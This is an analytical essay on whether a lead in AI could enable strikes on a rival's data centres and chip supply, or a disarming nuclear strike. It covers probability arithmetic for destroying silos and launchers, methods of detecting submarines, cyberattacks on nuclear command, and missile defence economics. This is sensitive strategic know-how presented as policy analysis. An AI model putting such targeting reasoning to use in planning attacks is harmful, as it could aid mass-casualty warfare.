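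Chip factories are fewer than data centres and harder to replace. But those that supply the United States are mostly in Taiwan, and destroying them would deprive nearly every other country, including China's trading partners, of advanced chips. To stop China's own production, the United States would have to bomb industrial sites on the Chinese mainland as well as data centres, which would make the attack look even more like the start of a general war. It would also have to keep the factories from restarting, since damage to one part of a factory may take only months to repair.

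At the end of 2025, about 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents that companies had bought were running, according to Epoch AI. The rest were on their way to data centres or awaiting installation. An attack on working data centres would miss most of these uninstalled chips, so their owners could use them to replace some of the lost computing power even if chip production stopped. The chips would still need buildings and power, so the most valuable sites after an attack might be those that were nearly finished when it began.

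### What a strike leaves behind

Developers keep what they have learned even if their chips are destroyed. Their algorithms are in papers and code, most of their researchers would survive, and they can store copies of a model's weights on ordinary drives. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025) contrasts this knowledge with compute, which is physical and comes from a narrow supply chain. It also cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability about every eight months.

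If algorithms keep improving at that rate, the recovery is considerably shorter. A state that loses half its compute, after its stock had been doubling every year, can train the same models as before after less than four months, instead of seven. After a 95 per cent loss, it needs about seven months instead of 12. Anthropic objects to treating algorithms as a substitute for compute, because researchers need compute to discover better algorithms. A state that has lost nearly all its chips would run fewer experiments, but it could still use what others publish.

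The leading developer could also take over much of the compute that survived an attack. The five American developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent. If the leading developer used 15 per cent of a country's compute and an attack destroyed 80 per cent of the country's chips, spread evenly, the remaining 20 per cent would still be more than the developer had before, though the government would have to take it from everyone else. Compute can also be transferred commercially. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents from its competitor xAI. However, chips scattered across different places would be less useful for large training runs than the same number together.

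China could also fall back on the chips its companies rent abroad, which ChinaTalk estimates at about a million H100-equivalents. These are largely in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. Bombing them would mean attacking a neutral country and, in some cases, American property. But the United States would not need to bomb them if it could order American cloud companies to cut off their Chinese customers. ChinaTalk doubts that China can use these chips for large training runs because of the delay in communicating with them, but that delay should matter little if the whole run is done at one foreign site.

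Smuggled chips are hard to count and even harder to bomb. Because the amounts of smuggled and rented compute are uncertain, an attacker would not know what fraction of China's compute it had destroyed. Destroying 1.5 million H100-equivalents would remove 83 per cent of all the compute available to China at the low end of ChinaTalk's range, but only 31 per cent at the high end.

Even after losing most of its computing power, a rival could still use the models it has already trained. If China lost 95 per cent of the compute on its territory, it would have about 90,000 H100-equivalents left. If one copy of a large model needs 16 of these, China could still run more than 5,000 copies, each answering many requests at once. That might be plenty for its armed forces. But if China relied on millions of copies to do research, the loss would be severe, because the amount of research would shrink with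 the number of chips. Once AI does most AI research, an attack that stops training would also remove most of the automated researchers.

### The need to strike again

To limit a rival's computing power, an attacker would have to keep striking. If the rival's stock of chips had been doubling every year and the first attack destroyed half of it, the stock would be back at its old level after seven months. To prevent further growth, the attacker would have to destroy the same amount at that point, again five months later, and again four months after that. It would need seven attacks in two years, the last two just over two months apart, because the number of new chips arriving each month would keep growing. Bombers that a country can no longer build are different, because each one destroyed is a lasting loss.

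If China had only the chips it made itself, 450,000 H100-equivalents a year, the attacker would need to strike about once every two years. A campaign against China under a complete embargo is therefore much more plausible than one against a country that can still import chips. But after the first attack, China would be better prepared, with its data centres dispersed and buried. Its nuclear forces would be intact throughout, and its leaders would have months or years to decide how to retaliate.

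Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that even the first attack is feasible, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. His claim may be too strong if a few sites hold most of the best chips, but it becomes more convincing each time the chips are spread across more sites.

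The best reply is that the attacker may need only one strike. If AI research had sped up so that the leader made three to five years of progress in one, a seven-month delay would equal 21 to 35 months of progress at the old rate. The rival would eventually regain its old level of compute, but by then the leader might have weapons that this level of compute was useless against. Anthropic thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 would be "enormously advantageous", though it wants to achieve this through export controls and measures against copying, not force.

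For one strike to be enough, the leader has to turn its extra progress into usable weapons before the rival recovers. In seven months, that is plausible only for software, such as a cyberweapon. Mazarr also expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, with some fields advancing years before others. In that case, the leader would make many useful improvements in the few months after an attack, but they probably wouldn't leave the rival helpless.

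A leader improving this fast would also have less need to attack, because a rival that could not speed up too would fall behind anyway. An attack would matter most if the rival was close behind and also accelerating, but such a rival would have nearly as good an AI to help it rebuild and retaliate. The argument for a single strike is strongest in the narrow case where the leader is only months from a decisive weapon, knows this, and fears that the rival will get one at almost the same time.

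### Riding out an attack

If recovery is quick enough, a potential attacker has little to gain. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) build on this idea in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. The strategy aims to avoid a disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger warns that countries could act unpredictably because of self-induced fears about what AGI will do.

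The model suggests that protecting the supply of new chips would speed recovery more than protecting existing data centres. Suppose the stock of computing power had been doubling every year before an attack. If dispersal and stronger buildings reduced the damage from 80 to 50 per cent of the stock, recovery would take seven months instead of ten. If the damage was 50 per cent in any case, protecting the supply so that all the planned chips arrived, instead of a quarter of them, would shorten recovery from 19 months to seven. A Rideout strategy that hardened American data centres but left the supply from Taiwan exposed would therefore fail to address the larger source of delay. Spare transformers, stocks of memory and factories outside Taiwan might do more to deter an attack than stronger data centres.

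*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog post, objects that such measures slow innovation in a competitive race. The delay need not be large. If a state whose stock of chips was doubling every year gave up a tenth of its new chips to fund resilience, it would be less than a month behind its original schedule after a year. That delay is worth accepting to protect against a long interruption, but not if the measures would shorten recovery by only a few weeks.

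The blog post's more serious objection is that AI might improve itself so fast that riding out an attack would only postpone defeat. A country could then recover all its compute and still be too late. The second element of Frelinger and Mueller's strategy, countering new weapons as they appear, is meant to help here, but it requires the United States to notice the weapons in time. The blog post calls this inconsistent, because Frelinger and Mueller doubt that states can tell when a rival is close to AGI but rely on intelligence about the weapons AGI makes possible. The two tasks differ, however, because a missile defence needs factories, test flights and crews, which are much easier to observe than progress inside a data centre. A new cyberweapon may need none of these, so Rideout offers less protection against the kind of weapon that a short lead is most likely to produce.

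The five largest American owners of AI chips could lose seven-eighths of their compute and still have about as much as there is in China. China would find it harder to withstand an attack because it has less compute and replaces it more slowly. The export controls that help keep China behind also make an American attack on its data centres more effective, and so give Chinese leaders more reason to fear one. Mazarr proposes that both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, but he concedes that there is too little trust for promises alone to be enough. For China to feel safe as well, the United States would have to accept some Chinese dispersal and stockpiling, which would also make American threats against Chinese data centres less credible.

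## Finding and destroying long-range missiles, submarines and bombers

Bombing a rival's data centres would leave its nuclear forces intact. To rule out nuclear retaliation, the leading state would have to destroy those forces too, in a disarming strike. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could make such a strike possible by the mid-2030s, mainly by making satellites, underwater drones and missiles much cheaper. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt this because they think the ocean is too hard to search and a threatened state has too many cheap ways to hide its weapons.

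### What an attacker would have to destroy

*United States nuclear weapons, 2026*, *Russian Nuclear Weapons, 2026* and *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) give detailed public estimates of the three arsenals. In the table, the numbers of American silos and submarines come from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The number of American bombers comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* and dates from 2022.

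| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silos for long-range missiles | 400 with missiles | 126 | 343, many of them empty |
| Long-range missiles on trucks | none | 198 | 132 |
| Missile submarines | 14 | 13 | 6 |
| Missiles those submarines can carry | 280 | 208 | 72 |
| Long-range nuclear bombers | 66 | 60 | 20 |
| Deployed warheads | about 1,770 | about 1,800 | perhaps 34 |

Outsiders can't check these numbers precisely. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026), an independent research project, counts only 112 Russian missiles in silos because it assumes that the silos for Russia's old heavy missiles are empty. *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) reports that US intelligence estimates that about a third of the silos at China's new bases hold missiles. China also has about 300 mobile launchers for the DF-26, a shorter-range missile that can reach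 Guam but not the American mainland. Perhaps a third of these launchers have a nuclear role.

The last row shows the largest difference between the three countries. China has about 620 warheads but keeps nearly all of them in storage, away from its missiles. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that up to 34 may be with operational forces, some perhaps on a submarine that is on patrol almost continuously. In peacetime, an attacker could therefore try to destroy China's warheads in storage, but China would have time to distribute them in a crisis.

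### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

If the rival has N launchers and the attacker destroys each one independently with probability p, then on average N × (1 − p) launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is p^N. The table applies these formulas to 100 launchers.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
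| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

A 95 per cent success rate against each of about 100 targets, though extraordinary in most kinds of fighting, almost guarantees that at least one survives. Even a 99.9 per cent rate leaves a one-in-ten chance of a survivor.

The probability p also depends on four steps all succeeding. The attacker has to find the launcher and track it until a weapon arrives, and the weapon has to work and land close enough. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of success, p is only about 96 per cent.

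Firing more weapons at each launcher helps with some of these tasks but not with others. Let f be the chance that the attacker knows where a launcher is, and k the chance that one weapon destroys a launcher whose position it knows. With n weapons per launcher,

p = f × (1 − (1 − k)^n).

Increasing n can never raise p above f. A state can make up for unreliable missiles by using enough warheads, but extra warheads don't help against a submarine it has failed to find.

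The assumption of independence is the weakest part of this arithmetic. An attacker uses the same satellites, software and types of missile against many launchers, so a method that works on one will often work on the others, and a countermeasure that protects one may protect them all. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the attacker's method works as planned, in which case it destroys each of 100 launchers with 99.9 per cent probability. In the remaining 10 per cent of cases, the rival has a countermeasure the attacker doesn't know about, and the probability of destroying each launcher falls to 60 per cent.

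The attacker's chance of destroying any particular launcher is then about 96 per cent. If the outcomes were independent, the chance that no launcher survives would be 1.5 per cent. In this example it is 81 per cent, but there is also a 10 per cent chance that around 40 survive. Correlation makes both a perfect strike and a catastrophic failure much more likely than the simple formula suggests, so the formula alone can't prove that a disarming strike is hopeless. Much depends on how sure the attacker can be that it hasn't missed an enemy countermeasure, and extra missiles don't make it any surer.

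### Silos

Anyone can find missile silos in commercial satellite images. Their owner relies on thick concrete, having many silos, and being able to launch the missiles within minutes of an attack warning.

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that concrete no longer offers much protection because missiles have become so accurate. By their calculations, an American land-based missile's chance of destroying a hardened silo rose from 54 per cent in 1985 to more than 74 per cent in 2017. For submarine-launched missiles, the chance rose from 9 to 80 per cent. They also thought that better sensors were making mobile weapons harder to hide. These improvements came before today's AI, and further improvements that don't depend on it are coming. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs*, analysts believe that a new fuze improves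 the Minuteman III's ability to destroy hardened silos by adjusting the height at which the warhead explodes.

If one warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying a silo, two have a 96 per cent chance. Firing two at each of China's 343 silos would leave about 14 intact on average. Firing four at each would have a 58 per cent chance of destroying them all, but would take 1,372 warheads. The United States has about 1,370 on its land-based and submarine-launched missiles, so it would have none left to attack China's other forces or deter Russia. It would need far fewer warheads if it knew which silos were empty. China therefore benefits from having more silos than missiles, as long as it can hide which ones it has filled.

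China is much further from being able to destroy American silos. Aiming two warheads at each of the 400 silos would require 800, and China has only about 620. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank that wants the United States to keep its silo-based missiles, sees their main value in the number of warheads an enemy would need to destroy them. Without them, it argues, an enemy could destroy the bombers at their bases and the submarines in port with relatively few weapons.

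AI could make missiles even more accurate by improving their guidance. Pimpale expects errors of a few metres, which would let an attacker use much smaller warheads and might reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands. But the attacker would have to test the new guidance in flight and install it on hundreds of missiles.

### Mobile launchers

Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep their truck-mounted missiles in garrisons at known locations in peacetime. The trucks become hard to hit only after their crews drive them out of the garrisons.

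Pimpale would look for dispersed launchers with radar satellites, which work at night and through clouds. He says these satellites now pass over a given region about once every 30 minutes. A truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour could be up to 30 kilometres away by the next pass, somewhere in a circle of about 2,800 square kilometres. If a satellite passed every minute, the circle would shrink to about three square kilometres. During a ten-minute missile flight, the truck could still move anywhere within an area of more than 300 square kilometres, so the missile could miss unless the attacker can redirect it on its way.

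Tracking trucks therefore requires almost continuous coverage. The United States plans to launch the first satellites for such a network in 2028. AI would have to pick out the missile launchers from other trucks. Winter-Levy agrees that this pattern recognition suits AI, especially since China displays its launchers in public parades. He adds that the United States probably already collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine.

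He and Lalwani expect the defender to respond with simple measures, such as putting nets over roads, moving the launchers at night, building decoys, or driving faster. Doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the area where it might be. In a crisis, the defender could also attack the satellites. Pimpale agrees that nets, decoys and tunnels are effective and thinks a state could introduce them within a few months. But he says the attacker can add other sensors, such as ordinary cameras that see through a metal mesh, until the defender has to build sealed tunnels. He argues that this would turn a cheap mobile force into an expensive fixed one.

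Expensive fixed missiles can still survive if the attacker doesn't know which shelters contain them. If China built nine convincing decoys for each of its 132 launchers, the United States would face 1,320 targets, almost as many as it has warheads on missiles. But the decoys would have to stay convincing for years. Their crews might take fewer precautions than the crews of real launchers, and AI would be good at noticing the difference.

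### The hunts for launchers in Iraq and Iran

In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition had almost complete control of the air and searched hard for the trucks from which Iraq fired Scud missiles. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers, but the US Air Force's survey after the war could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. Pilots sighted launchers on 42 occasions but located them well enough to attack on only eight. Iraq kept firing until the last days of the war.

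Israel was much more successful against Iran in June 2025. After 12 days of attacks, it claimed to have destroyed at least half of Iran's missile launchers. Iran was firing far fewer missiles at a time than at the start, but it still fired some on the last morning. Iran could also still attack its neighbours after the campaign. It struck Amazon's data centres there during the war of 2026, though with drones, which are much easier to hide and launch than large missiles.

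If Israel's claim is true, modern intelligence has probably made mobile launchers considerably more vulnerable than they were in 1991. But an attacker that destroyed half of Russia's mobile launchers would still leave 99, which is very far from a disarming strike. Israel also had 12 days, whereas a nuclear attacker has to succeed before the surviving crews can fire. And Israel could fly over much of Iran, which no attacker could count on doing over Russia or China.

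An attacker with nuclear weapons might not need to locate launchers as precisely as the air forces in these campaigns did, because a nuclear warhead can destroy a truck from some distance. But Iraq and Iran revealed many of their launchers by firing them, and a disarming strike has to destroy launchers before they fire.

### Submarines

Submarines are the hardest launchers to find. Seawater blocks radar and most radio waves, so navies mainly listen for submarines. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another, Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours. An attacker would have to find every submarine at the same moment in tens of millions of square miles of noisy ocean.

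There are fewer submarines than missile trucks to destroy, so an attacker is more likely to get them all. If ten American submarines were at sea and the attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each, it would have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all ten. But missing one would be far worse than missing a truck with a single missile, because an American submarine carries about 90 warheads on average.

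During the Cold War, the United States located Soviet missile submarines with microphones on the seabed, towed listening equipment and tapped communication cables. An American admiral who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, quoted by Pimpale, said he knew exactly where all the submarines were and had an attack submarine following each one at sea. The United States has probably since lost this ability. In 2018 a retired naval intelligence officer said it could not be highly certain of finding even China's relatively noisy submarines once a crisis began.

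#### Satellites

Pimpale's plan for finding the submarines again begins with two kinds of satellite. Radar can't penetrate the water, but under some conditions it can detect the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface. A captain can make the wake much fainter by going deeper and slowing down, and missile submarines on patrol usually have no reason to go fast.

Lidar, which sends out pulses of light and measures what comes back, can detect a submarine that isn't moving. Pimpale writes that it can reach a depth of 200 metres and that China is developing a system for 500. The first figure looks optimistic and the second very doubtful, because even in the clearest ocean water, blue light loses about 2 per cent of its strength with every metre. A pulse that goes down 200 metres and back keeps about one part in 3,000, before any losses in the air or at the submarine's dark hull. For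 500 metres, it keeps about one part in 600 million. In murky coastal water, where the loss may be 10 per cent a metre, practically nothing returns even from 200 metres. Clouds and ice also block lidar. An attacker could wait for a clear day, as Pimpale suggests, but it would need clear skies over every submarine at the same time.

#### Magnetic sensors and neutrinos

A submarine's steel hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, but the disturbance shrinks with the cube of the distance, so a sensor must become eight times as sensitive to double its range. Pimpale mentions a Chinese detector from 2017 with a possible range of six kilometres. One such sensor covers about 113 square kilometres, so an attacker would need more than 440,000 to cover 50 million square kilometres of ocean at once. If the sensors were ten times as sensitive, it would still need about 95,000. If they were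 a thousand times as sensitive, it would need about 4,400, which a rich state might be able to build, but they would work only if natural magnetic noise did not mask such faint signals.

The area to be searched matters as much as the sensor. Russia and China keep their missile submarines in "bastions", protected waters near their own coasts. To cover a bastion of one million square kilometres, an attacker would need about 9,000 of the six-kilometre sensors, and would have to operate them among hostile ships and aircraft trying to remove them. American submarines have no such protection, but they can spread out across the deep ocean.

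Pimpale also considers detecting submarines by the neutrinos their reactors emit, particles that no shielding can stop, though he admits that this idea is speculative. He estimates that a submarine's reactor emits about 10^18 neutrinos a second, so at a distance of 100 kilometres, neutrinos from the Sun would outnumber them by about 80 million to one. A detector would have to tell the two apart, and nearly all of both kinds would pass through it undetected.

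#### Underwater drones

Satellites might reveal a submarine briefly, but the attacker would need to know its location on the day of the strike. Pimpale suggests following it with underwater drones. AI could help a great deal, because drones can't communicate easily underwater and have to make their own decisions.

Power is a harder problem. Doubling a drone's speed takes about eight times as much power, so its batteries carry it only about a quarter as far. A nuclear submarine can outrun the drone, though speeding up makes the submarine noisier. Diesel engines would give a drone more range but are loud, and Pimpale thinks a small nuclear power source might take a year or more to develop. The submarine's navy could also route it past friendly ships or listening posts to detect any pursuers. Winter-Levy adds that a navy could play recordings of submarines underwater to create false targets.

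#### If research on sensors accelerated

Experts disagree about whether new technology will favor submarines or the forces hunting them. Pimpale reports that Lieber and Press expect it to favor the hunters, while Stefanick, who examined the possible technologies in more depth in 2025, concluded that submarines would gain more over the next 20 years. Pimpale accepts that Stefanick may be right if both sides improve together, but argues that a large lead in AI would give only one side many years of extra progress.

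*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper published by OpenAI, gives an example of what such progress might mean. In its scenario, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast by 2030. That would bring a century's worth of progress by 2040. The technology for finding submarines would then be about 50 years ahead of what planners had expected America's new Columbia class to face at the end of its service life, and the last of the 12 planned boats would not yet have gone on its first patrol. One possible source of progress is better superconductors, which would allow very sensitive magnetic sensors to work without extreme cooling.

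The example shows how poorly a submarine's long lifetime suits a world of very fast research, but it is not a forecast, and the paper avoids predicting dates. Kristensen and Korda report that the first Columbia is already about 17 months late. But even with research at ten times the normal pace, a one-year lead gives the attacker at most the knowledge about sensing that ten years at the normal pace would produce. The attacker still has to build the sensors and put them in the sea or in orbit. Faster research also can't change how quickly water absorbs light, although it might lead to a method that doesn't depend on light.

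Winter-Levy concedes that AI might invent a way of finding submarines that nobody has thought of. This is the best reason to worry that submarines could become vulnerable, but it is almost impossible to assess. Pimpale acknowledges that none of the methods he describes would be enough by itself, and no state can now find all of another's submarines.

### Bombers

Bombers on the ground are the easiest launchers to destroy. They stand at a small number of airfields that satellites can photograph every day. Crews need warning to fly them to safety, and neither the United States nor Russia normally keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers. An attack without warning might therefore destroy most of them with little or no help from AI.

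On 1 June 2025, Ukraine showed how little an attack on bombers can require. Its agents smuggled small drones into Russia in trucks and launched them near several air bases thousands of kilometres apart. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. Kristensen and colleagues believe the drones destroyed seven Tu-95 heavy bombers, which would be about a tenth of Russia's long-range bomber force. Russia can't replace them with new Tu-95s because production ended in the early 1990s, but it still builds a few Tu-160s, its other heavy bomber.

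The operation is good evidence that cheap weapons can destroy parts of a nuclear force without provoking a nuclear response. It is much weaker evidence that a disarming strike could succeed. According to President Zelensky, Ukraine prepared for a year and a half, yet about nine-tenths of Russia's long-range bombers survived. Bombers carry less than a quarter of the warheads that Russia's strategic forces can deliver. Even if Ukraine had destroyed every bomber, the missiles in silos, on trucks and in submarines could have delivered about 2,000 warheads.

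Defenders can also learn from such an attack. They can build shelters, spread the aircraft over more airfields and search trucks near the bases. These measures would help against drones but do little against nuclear missiles. The only real defence against those is to get the bombers into the air before the missiles arrive.

### An attack without warning

Pimpale considers a disarming strike most feasible in peacetime, when missile trucks are in their garrisons, bombers are on the ground and many submarines are in port. The attacker would then know where almost all of these weapons were. Its main problems would be striking quickly enough and dealing with the few submarines at sea. Missile defences, if they worked, might stop a small number of surviving missiles.

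China looks most vulnerable to this kind of attack. If it has only one missile submarine on patrol and nearly all its other warheads are in storage, the attacker's chance of complete success is at most its chance of finding that submarine. In principle, the United States might find it with conventional methods, by following it out of port. This vulnerability depends little on AI, and it weakens the argument that an attacker must always find many hidden weapons.

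The attacker would also have to know where China stores all its warheads, and estimates of China's arsenal have often been wrong. In 1984 American military intelligence thought China had between 150 and 360 warheads and might have more than 800 by 1994. In 1999 it predicted more than 460 by 2020, over twice the number the Pentagon reported in 2020. Kristensen and colleagues still can't reproduce the Pentagon's current figure of over 600 unless they assign up to 160 warheads to the new silos. If the attacker missed one storage site, dozens of warheads might survive together, a correlated failure that the simple arithmetic leaves out.

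China is also becoming a harder target. The Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, many of them at higher readiness. A strike that looks possible against China in 2026 may no longer be possible by the time an attacker has built the satellites needed to carry it out.

An attacker would also have to keep its preparations secret for the months it would need to move submarines, prepare bombers and coordinate its forces. Any leak would lead the victim to disperse its missile trucks and send more submarines to sea. Pimpale himself considers coordinating the attacker's forces the greatest uncertainty in overwhelming a rival's ability to launch in time.

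### What an attacker could field within a year

Pimpale's estimates of how long the work would take are the best guide to how much a short lead in AI could achieve, because he assumes strong help from AI throughout. The table also includes existing data and raised alert levels, for which he gives no time estimates.

| Measure | Who benefits | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Better analysis of existing images and sonar recordings | Attacker | Months |
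| Sending trucks and submarines out of their bases | Defender | Hours to weeks |
| Nets, decoys and simple tunnels | Defender | A few months |
| New satellites | Attacker | At least one to two years |
| A network for tracking submarines | Attacker | Two to four years |
| A new type of submarine | Defender | Five to seven years |

With a one-year lead, an attacker could field better software but little of the new hardware. Pimpale estimates that a state would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead before it could carry out a disarming strike. His argument therefore applies to a state whose lead lasts or grows over several years, and doesn't show that one year is enough.

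New submarines take a long time to build, which favours the attacker. If the attacker's sensors improved every year, a navy with old submarines could not replace them in time and would have to rely on decoys, different patrol areas and protection by other ships. A state that feared for its submarines could also keep more of its mobile missile launchers on the road, but the United States has no such launchers.

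In the short run, a rival should worry most about better software. It would see a new network of satellites and have reason to start hanging nets. Winter-Levy points out that a rival might not notice if the United States began using AI to analyse the intelligence it already had. The rival could then lose much of the protection of its mobile launchers without knowing that it needed to respond. But the software can find only what existing sensors have recorded, so the attacker would probably learn far more about trucks than about submarines in the deep ocean, and it could not test whether it had found them all.

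## Cutting command links and intercepting surviving missiles

A disarming strike that misses a few weapons could still succeed if their crews never receive the order to fire, or if the attacker shoots down the missiles in flight. Pimpale expects any attack on launchers to miss some of them, and thinks such a strike would be workable only with missile defence.

### How a launch order reaches the crews

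Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that the American network for commanding nuclear forces consists of more than 150 systems. Satellites look for the heat of missile launches, and ground radars track anything approaching. Command centres, some of them mobile, help leaders assess the evidence and consult one another. Communication links on the ground and in space then carry the decision to the crews.

A state that wants to fire the missiles in its silos before the attacker's warheads arrive has to do all this within about 30 minutes, the time a land-based missile takes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. Leaders have to receive the warning, work out who is attacking and authorise a response. Crews then have to launch the missiles, which need time to get clear of the area. These steps follow one another, so a delay in any of them delays the launch, and a missile a few minutes late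 may never leave its silo.

Winter-Levy suggests that delaying a launch order might give an attacker more time to find submarines and mobile launchers. The delay does less harm if the attacker has no means of finding them. A submarine it can't find is as safe after two hours as after ten minutes, and the captain can fire whenever the order arrives.

### Safeguards against losing contact

Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. AI makes little difference to them because their protection never depended on secrecy. States also use airborne command posts, large numbers of satellites, and separate networks with different frequencies and software. Delaney adds that a state can thoroughly isolate its nuclear command systems from other networks. Isolation makes an attack much harder but doesn't rule it out, since Stuxnet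 reached equipment at Natanz that had no internet connection.

Having many routes helps because the order only has to get through once. If an attacker had a 90 per cent chance of blocking each of five independent routes, it would have a 59 per cent chance of blocking them all. With ten routes, the chance falls to 35 per cent. Using different software on each route makes it less likely that one flaw will affect several of them.

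A state can also launch on warning, firing its missiles after it detects an attack but before the first warheads land. The earlier calculation that four warheads per silo might destroy every Chinese silo assumes that China's missiles are still inside. According to Pimpale, American, Russian and Chinese policies all permit launch on warning, though none promises it. A White House official said in 1997 that American policy was to wait for detonations, and Pimpale thinks this is probably still true. Russia announced in 2024 that it might use nuclear weapons once it had reliable information that a massive attack had crossed its border. A Chinese military document describes launching after China confirms an enemy launch but before the warheads explode.

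The obvious danger of launch on warning is a false alarm, since nobody can recall a launched missile. In 1980 an official telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to say that hundreds of missiles were on their way. Brzezinski was about a minute from calling the president when a second call told him it was a mistake. In 1983 a Soviet satellite registered sunlight reflected from clouds as a missile launch. If AI makes leaders fear for their silos, they may rely more on launch on warning, which would make a disarming strike less likely to succeed but also increase the risk of accidental war.

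Some states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarine commanders have procedures for judging whether a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. If they conclude that it has, they open a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which may tell them to retaliate. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, better known as the Dead Hand. Winter-Levy describes it as designed to retaliate automatically if the leadership appeared to have been destroyed. Pimpale says it only transferred authority to officers in a bunker, who could then decide whether to retaliate. He cites a retired Soviet general's account that planners considered full automation but rejected it because it risked accidental war.

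The difference matters for the risk of accidents, but either version undermines a plan to win by killing or isolating the leadership, because silence from the capital may start the retaliation that the attacker wanted to prevent. But Winter-Levy warns that a state that lets lower-ranking officers launch, for fear of losing contact with them, also increases the risk of an accident.

### Cyberattacks on nuclear command

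Winter-Levy considers cyber operations the most plausible way for AI to help an attacker cut off a nuclear response, and also the hardest to assess. He thinks nuclear networks probably already have exploitable flaws. A short lead in AI could matter more here than in submarine hunting, because finding flaws doesn't require new satellites or factories. Governments may also be slow to patch systems their survival depends on.

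He sees several obstacles, though. Nuclear command networks are probably among the best protected in any state. An attacker would need to keep its access until the day of the strike, and a victim that discovered the intrusion might conclude that an attack was coming. Testing is even harder than for other cyberweapons, because these networks are too secret to copy accurately and a trial on the real one could look like the start of a nuclear war.

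Pimpale, who is much more optimistic about disarming strikes, also thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack a launch-on-warning system outright. He expects AI to help an attacker cause delay or confusion. If so, a successful cyberattack would give the attacker more time to complete the strike, but a failed one could ruin the strike by giving the victim a reason to disperse its forces.

### What a missile shield would have to do

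The second way to stop surviving weapons is to destroy them in flight. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to defend against long-range missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of destroying a warhead. Firing four at the same warhead raises the chance to about 96 per cent, but the 44 interceptors are then enough for only 11 warheads. China has no known nationwide defence, and Russia's missile defence system covers only Moscow.

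Suppose that 20 missiles with four warheads each survive a disarming strike, somewhat more missiles than one Russian submarine carries. The table shows what would happen to the 80 warheads and how many interceptors the defence would need if each interceptor had an independent 55 per cent chance of success.

| Chance of stopping each warhead | Warheads that get through on average | Chance that none gets through | Interceptors needed |
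|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8 | 0.02% | 240 |
| 99% | 0.8 | 45% | 480 |
| 99.9% | 0.08 | 92% | 720 |

A defence that stopped 90 per cent of warheads would be far better than anything the United States has, but it would still let eight through. Even at 99 per cent, at least one warhead would be more likely than not to arrive.

The interceptor numbers are optimistic because they leave out decoys. A warhead spends most of its flight in space, where a light balloon moves as fast as a heavy bomb. If nine convincing decoys accompany each warhead, the defence faces 800 objects instead of 80 and needs 4,800 interceptors for 99 per cent protection. A good decoy will also fool every interceptor that uses the same sensors, so firing more of them at the decoy doesn't help.

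AI could help missile defenses tell warheads from decoys by combining data from many sensors. Pimpale also suggests hitting each object with a laser pulse, which would push a light decoy off course but hardly move a warhead. Winter-Levy objects that an AI would need reliable data about rivals' decoys, which those rivals have good reason to keep secret. They could also stage misleading missile tests to corrupt the data.

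### The price of a missile and the price of an interceptor

The cost-exchange ratio is how much one side must spend to counter each dollar the other side spends on weapons. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. The defender must then spend ten dollars for every dollar spent on missiles, so a rival can defeat the shield by building more missiles. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000 and the missile still cost $1 million, the defender would have to spend only ten cents for every dollar spent on missiles.

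For that to happen, the interceptor's price would have to fall by 99 per cent. Pimpale's main evidence that AI could greatly reduce such costs comes from the financial accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales, and AI might eventually do nearly all of this work. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes on production, which combines engineering with welding, assembly, materials and bought-in parts.

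These shares suggest a much smaller saving. If AI did all the research and administration at no cost, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. If it also halved production costs, they would fall by a factor of about four to six. A hundredfold reduction would require eliminating nearly all production costs too.

Pimpale answers part of this objection by pointing out that the price of purchased parts also covers a lot of office work. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, can cost more than $100,000, although its physical components may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for research and testing, and the maker has to recover that expense from a small number of sales. Large orders would therefore reduce the price even without AI.

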